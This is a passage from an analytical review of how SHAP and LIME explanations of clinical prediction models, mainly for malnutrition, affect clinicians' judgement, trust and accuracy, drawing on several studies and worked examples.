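The third patient is a 70-year-old man with an infected gallbladder. He ate normally until two days ago and his weight is steady, but his albumin is only 26 grams per litre. The model predicts a 66% risk of malnutrition, and albumin has by far the largest bar. A doctor who learned to treat albumin as a measure of nutrition will find this explanation convincing.

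*The Use of Visceral Proteins as Nutrition Markers* (Evans, Corkins and colleagues, 2021), a position paper from the American Society for Parenteral and Enteral Nutrition, traces that belief to an influential 1977 article on assessing hospital patients. Evans and colleagues argue that low albumin reflects inflammation. Inflamed blood vessels leak albumin into the surrounding tissue, and the liver may switch to making other proteins. In otherwise healthy people, albumin doesn't fall until they have starved for at least six weeks and their BMI has dropped below 12. Evans and colleagues also cite a study of 75 children with severe weight loss from eating disorders, none of whom had low albumin. They conclude that clinicians should not use albumin as a nutrition marker, and Jensen and colleagues advise against it too.

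When they see the albumin bar, a dietitian who knows this will doubt the prediction, while the doctor will trust it more.

The hip-fracture study contains a real chart much like this one. In *Development and validation of a machine learning–based model for diagnosing perioperative malnutrition*, the XGBoost model gives one patient a score of 0.87, or a risk of about 70%. An albumin of 27.1 grams per litre contributes 0.84, more than any other input. The model has no input for C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, so the chart cannot directly show whether inflammation caused the low albumin. The paper describes albumin as an indicator of chronic nutritional status, but also explains that it falls sharply during acute inflammation, which a broken hip causes.

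But the developers present this patient as malnourished, so the prediction was apparently right. Albumin may well improve such a model's accuracy, because inflammation is one of the GLIM criteria the study used to define malnutrition. Evans and colleagues also accept that low albumin can identify people who are likely to become malnourished if they aren't fed properly. A dietitian who dismissed every flag that listed albumin as the top feature would dismiss some good ones.

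Even a model's developers can accept a chart they should question. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) describes models trained on data from 233 people who had had weight-loss surgery to classify whether each person's type 2 diabetes was in remission. One SHAP chart explains why a neural network gave a 27-year-old only a 24% chance of being in remission. The developers point to the person's one meal and four snacks a day, weight regain and "persisting hyperglycemia", or high blood sugar.

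The patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 5.5%. The study defines remission as an HbA1c below 6.5% at least three months after stopping all diabetes drugs, and this patient was not taking diabetes tablets. Unless the patient used insulin or had only just stopped treatment, the diabetes was in remission and the prediction was wrong. The developers used these facts from the chart to justify the prediction, when they should have made them doubt it.

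They may even have read the chart backwards. Its base value of 0.385 is much closer to the 37% of patients who were not in remission than to the 63% who were. The 24% may therefore be the patient's chance of not being in remission, in which case the model was right and the explanation was wrong.

### Why a bar doesn't show what to change

People who see that an input raised their risk naturally want to change it. An invented model that predicts complications after surgery from BMI alone shows why this can go wrong:

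| BMI | 18 | 22 | 26 | 30 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If equal numbers of patients have each BMI, the average risk is 0.28. With only one input, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average. Patients with a BMI of 22 and patients with a BMI of 30 both get a SHAP value of −0.08, but gaining weight would lower the predicted risk for those at 22 and raise it for those at 30.

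The bar also depends on the baseline, which is the group that supplies the average. If the developers compared everyone with patients whose BMI is 26, the average would be 0.10 and both bars would change from −0.08 to +0.10. BMI would then appear to raise the risk, although neither the model nor the patients had changed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this is a general problem. Its theorem covers attribution methods with two properties, both of which SHAP has. The first is local accuracy, which makes the bars in a SHAP chart add up. The second is that when a model sums a separate effect for each input, each attribution depends only on that input's own effect.

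Now consider any rule for judging from a patient's attribution whether raising an input would raise or lower the prediction. Let specificity be the rule's guaranteed chance of recognizing a rise, whichever model it faces, and sensitivity its guaranteed chance of recognizing a fall. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee a better chance of being right than a coin toss, which has a 0.5 chance in either case.

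The proof relies on the average including patients very different from the one on the chart. In the BMI example, raising the predicted risk at a BMI of 18 from 0.50 to 0.90 would raise the average to 0.36. The bar for the patient with a BMI of 30 would double to −0.16, even though the model's predictions for people like him would not change. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever the model does near the patient, adjusting it elsewhere can produce any attribution.

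This is a worst-case result for flexible models such as neural networks. It doesn't strictly cover the decision trees common in nutrition research, because their predictions change in steps, although a set of trees could easily reproduce the BMI table. It also doesn't apply to linear models. In the hip-fracture study's logistic regression, each drop of one gram per litre in albumin raises the score by 0.11. A patient 5 grams per litre below average would get a bar of +0.55, and anyone who knew the average could work out the effect of one gram.

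Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on eight standard datasets. They varied one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the change in the prediction with the attribution. SHAP did little better than guessing at showing which way to move an input or whether the prediction was sensitive to that input. LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing. The experiments involved no clinicians or patients.

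They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. This gives some technical support to Babic and colleagues' proposal that users should be able to change the inputs themselves. A dietitian could enter a BMI of 28 instead of the patient's actual 30 and see whether the predicted risk falls.

That would still show only what the model predicts, not what would happen to the patient. In the diabetes study, eating one meal a day had the largest bar for the 27-year-old, at −0.080. A patient who saw it might start eating more often to try to stay in remission. But the researchers recorded meals and remission at the same time, so some people may have changed how they ate because their diabetes had returned. Algeffari and colleagues warn that SHAP values don't show causes. They also suggest that care after surgery should focus on weight regain and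 diet if these best distinguish the two groups. That is a reasonable idea to test in a trial, but the chart can't establish it.

### Correlated inputs, small samples and conflicting methods

BMI and weight loss carry much of the same information, which can make the bar for either hard to interpret. Suppose half the patients in a hospital have both a low BMI and recent weight loss, and the other half have neither. One model starts from a risk of 0.20, adds 0.40 for weight loss and does not use BMI. Another starts from 0.20 and adds 0.20 for each. The two models make the same prediction for every patient in the hospital, so testing their accuracy there could not distinguish them.

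For a patient with both findings, the first model's SHAP chart gives weight loss +0.20, while the second model's chart gives weight loss and BMI +0.10 each. A dietitian who saw only the second chart might think weight loss was half as important as the first suggests. The choice of model matters when a man has lost weight but still has a high BMI. The first model predicts a risk of 0.60 for him and the second predicts 0.40. The second chart helps here because it shows his BMI cancelling out the weight loss, and a dietitian can object to that.

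The hip-fracture study shows a similar pattern with appetite. Poor appetite was the second most important of eight inputs in the random forest but only sixth in XGBoost. The developers suggest that XGBoost may have picked up part of appetite's effect from the score for other illnesses. They also used a different measure of importance for each model, which probably explains some of the difference in ranking. Within XGBoost, albumin ranked second by one measure and fourth by SHAP. When they removed both appetite and BMI and rebuilt their models, the AUC fell by at most 0.07. A low attribution for appetite therefore doesn't mean appetite is unimportant, since other inputs can carry some of the same information.

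Small samples make rankings less reliable. Algeffari and colleagues recalculated their SHAP values on 200 random resamples of the training data, and the top five inputs stayed the same in 70% of them. The SHAP values for individual patients may vary more, because a ranking averages over many people.

Changing the type of model also changed the list of top inputs. The neural network and a random forest shared four of their top five, but the fifth was use of diabetes tablets for the neural network and HbA1c before surgery for the random forest. The researchers had decided in advance to count this much overlap as consistent. It probably is consistent enough for a general picture of remission, but it is less reassuring for a patient whose treatment depends on the fifth input.

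SHAP and LIME can also disagree about a single model, as they did about weight loss in the earlier malnutrition example, and can even give a feature opposite signs. For the surgical patient with a BMI of 30, SHAP gives −0.08 because his risk is below average. A LIME model fitted to BMIs close to 30 would slope upwards because the risk rises with BMI in that range. Neither result is a mistake, but a dietitian who saw both "BMI lowered the risk" and "BMI raised the risk" would need to know what each method measures.

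### What an explanation can add to a decision

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask how much an explanation computed only from a model and its inputs could improve a decision. They begin with an ideal user who knows how often each combination of findings goes with each outcome and always chooses the best action. Let $X$ be the patient's findings, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $Z$ the explanation, and let $R$ be the ideal user's average result with the information listed beneath it. Then

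$$R_{X\cup\hat Y\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat Y}$$

The explanation gives the ideal user no new information, because it is a function of things that user already has. If $X$ includes all the model's inputs, the prediction gives no new information either. Real people can't extract everything from a patient's record, so the prediction and the explanation may both help them. Guo and colleagues therefore see any benefit from an attribution as coming from the difference between real and ideal users.

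They measure that gap in three steps, illustrated here with a ward of 100 patients. The dietitian scores 1 point for assessing a malnourished patient and 0 for assessing a well-nourished one. She scores 0.5 for leaving a patient out, because she can use the time elsewhere. The model's inputs separate 30 high-risk patients, 24 of whom are malnourished, from 70 low-risk patients, 6 of whom are malnourished.

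| Who gets an assessment | Points |
|---|---|
| Nobody (best choice without information on individuals) | 50 |
| 15 of the 30 high-risk patients, picked at random | 54.5 |
| All 30 high-risk patients | 59 |
| All 30, plus the 6 malnourished patients in the low-risk group | 62 |

The inputs raise the ideal user's score from 50 to 59. Guo and colleagues call this 9-point gain the theoretic value of explanation, and it is the same for every type of explanation. If the dietitian distrusts the model and assesses only half the high-risk patients, she scores 54.5. An explanation could help her recover the remaining 4.5 points, which are its potential human-complementary value. The behavioural value is her actual gain when researchers give her the explanation in an experiment. If a SHAP chart led her to assess 6 more of the high-risk patients, chosen at random, she would gain 1.8 of the 4.5 points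 on average.

The last row of the table assumes that all 6 malnourished patients in the low-risk group have fluid hiding their weight loss, and that the dietitian can see the swelling. The extra 3 points come from information the model lacks, so a chart could help her gain them only by prompting her to look for swelling. A note that the model is unreliable in patients with swelling might do this better, even though it would be the same for every patient. Guo and colleagues similarly argue that accuracy summaries can be more useful than a detailed explanation if they lead people to use information that only they have.

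For the same reason, they disagree with Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. A chart may still lead a dietitian to the right part of the record even if it verifies nothing. Jessica Hullman, in the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, describes a way this might work, in which people compare the model's use of the inputs with their own idea of how the inputs relate to the outcome. This comparison helps with the mistyped weight, because the dietitian's idea is sound, but fails with albumin if her idea is the outdated one.

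Guo and colleagues tried the method on a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The patients' data improved the ideal user's result by about 25%. When the ideal user saw only an explanation, SHAP and LIME were less useful than the most similar earlier case, and all the explanations were far less useful than the full data. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so this test provides little evidence about how clinicians would respond.

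They also reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting words with LIME raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about the model's reasons, so most of the benefit may have come from something else, such as reading more carefully or following the AI more often. In another study, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, explanations changed accuracy by at most 2 points. Guo and colleagues found that those explanations contained almost nothing useful that people hadn't already worked out from the text.

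A hospital could make the same check before buying an explanation tool. It would record dietitians' decisions without the tool, confirm which patients were malnourished, and calculate how much better an ideal user could do with the same records. If the dietitians' decisions and the model's inputs together predicted malnutrition better than the inputs alone, the dietitians must have had information that was missing from the inputs. If an ideal user could do little better than the dietitians, even a perfect chart would not be worth the time they spent reading it.

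### Finding faults across many patients

Defenders of attributions can accept much of this and still want developers to use them, because charts for a thousand patients might reveal that the model lacks a measure of fluid, even though a single chart can't. Developers could collect the malnourished patients the model missed and find that steady weight lowered the predicted risk for many of them. If an unusual number of these patients had liver or heart disease, the developers would have good reason to add a measure of fluid. They would need confirmed diagnoses to know which patients the model had missed, but the attributions would give them a place to start looking for the cause.

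A summary chart also makes the albumin problem easier to catch. If the chart shows that a model relies heavily on albumin, one nutrition specialist can question this for all future patients, so each doctor doesn't have to know about the 2021 position paper. The developers can then add C-reactive protein or retrain the model without albumin and see what changes.

Algeffari and colleagues describe SHAP mainly as a way to check that a model fits clinical knowledge. In their model, SHAP ranked weight regain first, and removing it lowered the AUC more than removing any other single variable, from 0.889 to 0.834. But weight regain, current HbA1c and several other inputs were measured at the same time as remission, and remission is defined partly by HbA1c. Removing all of these inputs lowered the AUC to 0.760. SHAP's list of sensible medical factors could have made the original model look sound.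 The researchers recognized the problem because they knew when each variable was measured. The exact drops are uncertain, since the test set had only 23 patients.

Developers shouldn't rely on SHAP alone to rule out a fault. Bilodeau and colleagues show that an input can have an attribution of zero even though changing it would change the prediction. If a developer worries that a malnutrition model has learned which ward a patient is on, a short bar for "ward" in a SHAP plot doesn't rule that out. Changing the ward in the records and running the model again is a more direct test.

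Guo and colleagues found some evidence that explanations can help answer questions about a model itself. They trained two text models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without, and asked a language model standing in for a human auditor to tell which was which. Explanations listing the five most important internal features raised its accuracy by 4 percentage points. The improvement was small, and the explanations were not SHAP or LIME attributions. But they contained nearly all the information needed for the task, so a better auditor could have gained much more from them.

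## Does stated trust show that decisions improved?

Researchers often judge whether a SHAP chart helps clinicians by asking them to rate it. A questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no confirmed diagnoses, so developers can add one to almost any modelling study. Much of the favourable evidence on attributions consists of such ratings.

Algeffari and colleagues asked five clinicians at one institution to score the SHAP output from their diabetes remission model on seven items, apparently out of 5. Mean scores ranged from 3.60 to 4.60. The clinicians gave high scores for how well the top factors, such as weight regain and BMI, matched clinical experience. They scored the charts lower, at 3.60 for the summary plot and 3.80 for the waterfall plot. Two of them said the summary plot needed more explanation, and an endocrinologist warned that colleagues without data science training might mistake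 a large SHAP value for a large clinical effect.

With five raters, one person changing one answer by one point would account for the whole 0.2 difference between the two charts' mean ratings. The ratings also don't show whether anyone could use the charts to judge a prediction. The waterfall plot in the paper is for the 27-year-old whose diabetes seems to have been in remission, although the developers read the chart as evidence that it wasn't. None of the comments they report mentions this. A clinician could have found the chart readable without noticing that the prediction didn't fit the patient. Algeffari and colleagues say that the ratings reflect hypothetical willingness to use the output, not clinical benefit.

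Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, surveyed 12 cardiologists about a model that detects abnormal heartbeats. A language model had turned the SHAP values for each beat into a short written report. Eleven of the 12 agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The 95% confidence interval for the proportion whose trust increased is 61.5% to 99.8%, so most cardiologists like these would probably also report increased trust.

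The survey shows that the cardiologists liked the reports, but they did not see any predictions without reports, so each had to guess how much they would have trusted the model otherwise. Khalid and colleagues also don't mention including any wrong predictions. On the test data, about 7% of the beats that the model flagged as abnormal were normal, and it sometimes confused two kinds of premature beat. If the researchers had included a few of those mistakes and asked the cardiologists to classify the beats themselves, they could have found out whether the reports helped anyone catch an error.

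### Judging the fat content of a meal

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues collected ratings and decisions from the same people in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). Their experiment also included a group that saw advice without an explanation. The later carbohydrate experiment had no such group.

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI gave the right answer for 18 of the meals. The analysis covered 102 American adults recruited online, of whom 18 worked alone, 19 saw only the AI's answer and 65 saw its answer with an explanation.

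For half of the meals, those 65 people saw a list of the main ingredients that the AI had recognized, and for the rest they saw four photographs of meals that it had classed as similar. Neither kind of explanation was SHAP or LIME, and neither assigned numbers to the inputs, but both could reveal a mistake. In one case the AI misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could discover by comparing the example photographs with the meal.

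| | No AI | Advice only | Advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 46% | 68% | 74% |
| Stated trust (out of 5) | – | 3.17 | 3.56 |
| Found the AI helpful (out of 5) | – | 3.26 | 3.78 |
| Felt they understood the recommendation (out of 5) | – | 3.67 | 3.84 |

Trust and accuracy rose together here, but following the AI's advice more often could by itself produce a gain in accuracy of this size. Anyone who agreed with the AI every time would have scored 75%, slightly more than the people with explanations did. If people followed right and wrong advice at the same rate, raising that rate from 86% to 98% would raise their accuracy from 68% to 74%.

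People who saw explanations rejected wrong advice much more often than right advice. People who saw only the advice may have done the same, but Buçinca and colleagues don't report that group's accuracy when the advice was wrong. We therefore can't tell whether the explanations reduced overreliance, underreliance or both.

The evidence for the gain is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. The test appears to treat every answer as a separate observation, although each person gave 24 answers and only 19 people saw advice alone. Reassuringly, the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the experiment with almost the same design.

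The comparison between the two kinds of explanation is more reliable because the same 65 people saw both. The figures for following advice in this table come from the reported accuracy, since people who answer a yes-or-no question wrong when the AI is wrong must have followed its advice.

| | Ingredient lists | Example plates |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (out of 5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Followed right advice | 81% | 78% |
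| Followed wrong advice | 52% | 37% |
| Followed advice overall | 74% | 68% |
| Correct answers overall | 73% | 74% |

People trusted the AI more when it gave ingredient lists than when it gave example plates, and 63% preferred the lists. They also followed its advice more often with the lists, mostly because they accepted more of its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with example plates. In this comparison, higher stated trust accompanied more compliance, not a better ability to tell good advice from bad. Building the version that participants preferred would therefore have led to more overreliance.

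Overall accuracy was almost the same with both kinds of explanation, so the developer would not have noticed the problem from it either. The exact size of the difference on wrong advice is uncertain because each person saw only three wrong suggestions with each kind.

### Predicting the AI's answer instead of making a decision

Researchers often test explanations by asking people to predict what a model will do, on the assumption that someone who can predict its answers must understand how it works. Buçinca and colleagues tried this with another 183 people and the same photographs. They told participants how much fat each meal really contained and asked what the AI would decide.

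In the prediction task, however, people preferred the example plates. They gave the AI an average trust rating of 3.55 with example plates and 3.40 with ingredient lists, and 62% said they would rather use the version with example plates to judge the fat content of food. Their predictions were right 64% of the time with either explanation. When the explanation contained a mistake, they were right 40% of the time with example plates and 41% with ingredient lists. The prediction task therefore gave no sign that one explanation would help people catch more errors in the decision task.

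Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks require different amounts of attention to the explanation. To predict the AI's answer, a person has to study what it has recognized. With an ingredient list, that means remembering that cream cheese is fatty and estimating how much fat the other ingredients add. Participants rated the lists as more mentally demanding, and 61% said they required more thinking. People who had to do that work seem to have preferred the easier explanation.

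In the decision task, participants could glance at the list and accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that many did so to avoid effort, and that explanations that looked demanding may also have made the AI seem more competent. This is plausible, but the researchers did not ask participants in that task how demanding the explanations were. The explanations also differed slightly between the tasks, because those in the decision task stated the AI's answer.

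A smaller study supports the idea that attention matters. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while describing their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the example plates and nine said they trusted them more, like the people who had predicted the AI's answers. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely. Many of them also seemed to accept more wrong advice with the example plates, which contradicts the main experiment, but 11 people are too few to be sure. A dietitian who talks through a SHAP chart with a researcher beside her may likewise read it far more carefully than she would on the ward, in which case her opinion of it is weak evidence of how she would use it there.

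### Trust and behaviour with LIME

Ratings can also make an explanation look more harmful than it is. In *AI Trust*, de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) asked 211 people recruited online to play a game in which they decided whether to eat or avoid 12 mushrooms and learned after each decision whether it had been a good one. Everyone played twice, once with advice from a model that was 96% accurate on test data and once with advice from a model that was 60% accurate. About a third of the players saw LIME explanations, another third saw no explanations, and the rest saw counterfactual examples, which show how a mushroom would have to differ for the model to change its answer. The counterfactual examples made no clear difference to trust or behaviour.

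| | No explanation | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the AI's trustworthiness (out of 7) | 4.50 | 4.98 |
| Followed the good model | 84% | 93% |
| Followed the poor model | 84% | 75% |
| Followed advice, average of both games | 84% | 84% |

LIME raised the trustworthiness rating whether the model was good or poor. According to the paper's abstract, explanations seem to lead to overreliance when a system's performance isn't guaranteed. Yet players with LIME followed the good model more, and the poor model less, than players without explanations did. Their behaviour was more appropriate, even though their ratings suggested indiscriminate trust. This difference doesn't show up in the average rate of following advice across both models.

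The ratings did reflect which model was better, at least when people got feedback after every choice. Across all the players, the average rating was 5.34 for the good model and 4.05 for the poor one, a much larger gap than the one between LIME and no explanation.

The experiment is one of the few to test LIME on a decision about food, but it doesn't show that LIME helped people recognize individual mistakes. De Brito Duarte and colleagues compare a good model with a poor one rather than right advice with wrong advice. They also suggest that players noticed the uncertainty shown in the LIME display, so a plain statement of the model's confidence might have worked as well. Even with LIME, players agreed with the poor model 75% of the time. If that model was wrong about 40% of the mushrooms in the game, they must have followed more than a third of its wrong advice.

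### Trust and accuracy among clinicians

Clinicians' trust ratings can fail to reflect a substantial change in accuracy. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) reports a breast cancer experiment in which 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classified scans as healthy, benign or malignant. They first worked alone, then used four increasingly informative displays in turn, with ten scans per display. None of the displays used SHAP or LIME.

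| What the AI showed | Stated trust (out of 5) | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | 3.03 | 74% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 2.98 | 74% |
| Diagnosis, probabilities and tumour location | 3.09 | 66% |
| All of these, with low- and high-confidence areas | 2.89 | 67% |

The clinicians were more accurate with every display than they had been alone. But they did significantly worse when the AI also showed the tumour's predicted location than when it gave only a diagnosis. Trust did not change significantly, and accuracy was lowest with the display that had the highest trust.

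This doesn't prove that the tumour location misled anyone. All the clinicians saw the displays in the same order, so they may have been tired by the end. If everyone saw the same ten scans with each display, one extra hard-to-classify scan could explain most of the drop. Whatever the cause, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points while the clinicians' trust ratings barely changed.

Rezaeian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between how much clinicians trusted the AI's suggestions for individual scans and how much they agreed with them. Clinicians who agree with a mistaken diagnosis will therefore tend to report high trust in it, as will those who agree with a correct one, so a high rating doesn't show that the diagnosis was right.

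An attribution doesn't always raise trust or compliance. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Pálfi and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of general practitioners who used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk from symptoms and risk factors. In the first, the algorithm's advice changed doctors' inclination to refer a patient 26% of the time but completely reversed their decision only 3% of the time. The changed decisions were closer to clinical guidelines. In the second, Pálfi and colleagues added a chart of how much each factor weighed in a patient's result, based on the model's regression coefficients. The chart improved neither trust in the algorithm nor use of its advice, and they suspected that the doctors found it difficult to understand.

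That result is evidence against both the critics' fear that almost any explanation makes people more compliant and the hope that attributions will speed adoption. It also differs from the blood-order experiment, in which SHAP led doctors to give more weight to the advice. The chart was a feature attribution but not SHAP or LIME, and the two groups of doctors were making very different decisions.

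*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes that general practitioners don't see many patients with possible cancer, so they also have few chances to learn when such an algorithm is wrong. But a dietitian who assesses everyone with a high malnutrition score soon learns how common false alarms are, so her trust may partly reflect the model's record. She learns much less about the patients the model missed, because she may never see them.

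Ratings of understanding have similar problems. In Rago and colleagues' comparison of SHAP and Occlusion-1, 94 members of the public rated their understanding of the SHAP charts at 5.6 out of 10, and 69 medical students rated theirs at 6.2. But when asked to pick the correct description of a SHAP bar's percentage from four options, both groups did about as well as if they had guessed. Most people could still name the factor with the longest bar. A dietitian who says she understands a SHAP chart may mean only that she can see which factor has the longest bar. Rago and colleagues also cite a study of intensive-care doctors by Nagendran and colleagues, in which self-reported understanding did not correlate with how much explanations affected behaviour.

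### Ratings in a systematic review

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed research published up to March 2023. They screened 778 articles and kept ten that tested explanations on practising clinicians and measured trust. Five studies found that explanations increased trust, two found that they could raise or lower it, and three found no effect or reached no conclusion. They conclude that a majority of the studies found an increase, which is true only if the two mixed studies are included. Every study had at least a moderate risk of bias, and none was about nutrition.

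The evidence in all five favourable studies was clinicians' own statements about their trust or their intention to use the system. One study tested SHAP explanations for predictions of drug-resistant infections, but the paper does not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how their trust was measured. In another study, of people working in pathology, 70% of participants agreed that explanations had increased their trust. The cardiologists in the 2026 survey responded similarly.

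Rosenbacke and colleagues describe accuracy results for only two of the ten studies, and they do not state how many measured accuracy. Cabitza and colleagues asked 13 radiologists to evaluate knee images and found no association between confidence and accuracy.

Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays, with or without explanations marked on the image, to 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists. The internal and emergency medicine physicians diagnosed more accurately with the marks, while the radiologists did not clearly benefit. Neither group became meaningfully more confident. So accuracy can improve without a change in how people feel about the AI. But the study's title refers to "correct explainable AI advice", and doctors can become more accurate just by following correct advice more often.

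Rosenbacke and colleagues also describe Naiseh and colleagues' study of chemotherapy prescriptions, which involved 41 medical practitioners. The practitioners were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect ones. Critics of attributions expect this pattern, and a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed it.

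### Measures that separate judgement from compliance

If $H$ is the share of right advice that people follow and $F$ is the share of wrong advice that they follow, a simple measure of how well they tell the two apart is

$$D=H-F$$

Someone who accepts everything scores 0, and so does someone who rejects everything or tosses a coin. In the fat-content experiment, $D$ was 0.81 − 0.52 = 0.29 with ingredient lists and 0.78 − 0.37 = 0.41 with example plates. Overall accuracy hid this difference because it also depends on $p$, the share of advice that is right:

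$$\text{accuracy}=pH+(1-p)(1-F)$$

With $p$ at 0.75, cases with right advice counted three times as much toward overall accuracy as cases with wrong advice. If half of the advice had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 65% with ingredient lists and 71% with example plates.

A good dietitian who ignores the model can get a high $D$, because her own diagnoses will often match its right predictions and differ from its wrong ones. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that sees the same predictions without the explanation. If they assign people to the groups at random, a higher $D$ in the group with the explanation is evidence that the explanation improved judgement. They should also report $H$ and $F$.

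The standard for judging decisions must also be independent of the model. *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm* describes an experiment in which general practitioners judged invented patients before and after seeing an algorithm's output. The researchers assessed whether referrals became more appropriate under a British guideline that sets the referral threshold at a 3% risk of cancer. This comes closer to measuring good decisions than a trust rating does. But if the patient's risk comes from the algorithm, as it did when Rago and colleagues sorted their invented patients into high and low risk, a doctor who copies the algorithm will always appear to follow the guideline.

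A malnutrition study could easily make the same mistake by counting a decision as right whenever it matches the model's score. To avoid this, a dietitian who hasn't seen the scores could examine every patient, including those with low risk scores, and the researchers could judge the decisions against the dietitian's diagnoses.

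## Can clinicians who treat nutritional problems use SHAP output?

An attribution can improve a clinician's judgement only if she knows the model's inputs well enough to notice when one looks wrong or shouldn't matter. Most dietitians can do this for weight loss and appetite, but far fewer can do it for inputs taken from scans, such as measurements of a hip muscle.

### A cachexia model that reads scans

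The LuCaPET project is developing a deep learning model to predict cachexia in lung cancer patients from PET/CT scans, which show the organs and how much of a sugar-like tracer each one takes up. Clinicians currently recognize cachexia only after wasting has begun, but the model would alert them before they could see wasting or measure weight loss.

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers interviewed 13 clinicians who dealt with lung cancer cachexia at hospitals in Austria, Italy and Germany, and published the results in December 2025. The clinicians were four oncologists, three specialists in nuclear medicine, three in palliative care, and one each in endocrinology, respiratory medicine and radiotherapy. None was a dietitian. About half had used clinical AI tools, mostly in research.

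Seven of the 13 said that an alert about early cachexia would need an explanation, while four called one "nice to have". Some wanted to be able to tell patients why they should start treatment. One wanted to check whether a mistyped weight had caused the alert. A list of this model's inputs might not reveal such an error, because the inputs are measurements from the scan. PET software usually adjusts tracer uptake for body weight, so a typo could distort many of these measurements.

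A few clinicians at first misunderstood the term "explanation". One hoped it would show "what part of the nutrition needs to be substituted very quickly", such as protein. This was a sensible request, but a SHAP bar doesn't show what to change. Another thought the term meant instructions for using the tool. The interviewers corrected these clinicians and asked again.

They then showed each clinician a SHAP display for an imaginary patient. It listed the five features that had contributed most to the prediction, with a percentage for each, and a much longer list in the same order. The features were measurements of organs and tissues that a program called MOOSE outlines on the scan, including muscles of the buttock and hip, the pancreas, and fat in the torso and under the skin. The interviewer explained how to read the display before asking about it.

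| | Yes | Partly | No | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an explanation essential? | 7 | – | 4 | 2 |
| Are you familiar with these features? | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Could you judge whether the prediction is valid? | 2 | – | 10 | 1 |

Clinicians who were familiar with the features often knew little more than their names. One claimed to know all of them, then agreed that some were familiar only by name. Another thought every clinician should know the terms, but could have checked the prediction only by waiting to see whether the patient developed cachexia. The interviewers suspect that some people overstated their knowledge because they felt they were being tested.

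The two clinicians who felt able to judge the prediction both worked in nuclear medicine. One of the oncologists had said that they would not use an AI alert unless someone explained it to them, but after seeing the explanation they said, "whether this is correct or not is something that I can't evaluate".

The researchers call this kind of explanation "hyper-selective". It was already well known that an explanation that suits a doctor may be useless to a patient, but in these interviews it was also useless to some specialists who deal with the same disease. Only the nuclear medicine specialists, who do not treat the patients, understood the features and could use the explanation. The oncologists and palliative care doctors who treat the patients could not use it or explain the prediction to them. A written report might not help much, since one nuclear medicine specialist said that colleagues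 mainly read the conclusion.

The researchers also expect such a tool to shift decisions about early cachexia from the treating doctors to nuclear medicine. A specialist there might spot an implausible muscle measurement but not know that the patient has barely eaten for two weeks.

Thirteen interviews are enough to show that this mismatch can happen, but not how often it does. The link with specialty is probably not due to chance, because if specialty made no difference, there would be a less than 5% chance that both people who felt able to judge the prediction came from nuclear medicine. But the researchers recruited whoever was available, and they used one invented patient and a tool still in development.

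They also asked the clinicians whether they felt able to judge the prediction, but did not test whether the clinicians could. The nuclear medicine specialists might have missed a wrong prediction. Some of the others might have done better if SHAP had come with a clinical interpretation, as it did in the blood-order experiment.

### Heart failure and familiar blood tests

The 15 German clinicians in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* had a big advantage over the oncologists because they routinely interpreted all seven of the model's inputs, which the researchers required of participants. They were 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. The model used blood measurements such as NT-proBNP, hemoglobin, potassium and creatinine to predict whether a patient's heart failure was about to suddenly worsen.

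Each clinician saw three explanations of one patient's prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactual examples showing how different blood values would change the risk, and a short rule from a method called Anchors, with thresholds for two of the blood values.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. But seven were unsure about some part of the SHAP chart, such as its axis labels, even though everyone had received a short introduction to each explanation. One cardiologist admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Most found the chart intuitive once someone had explained it.

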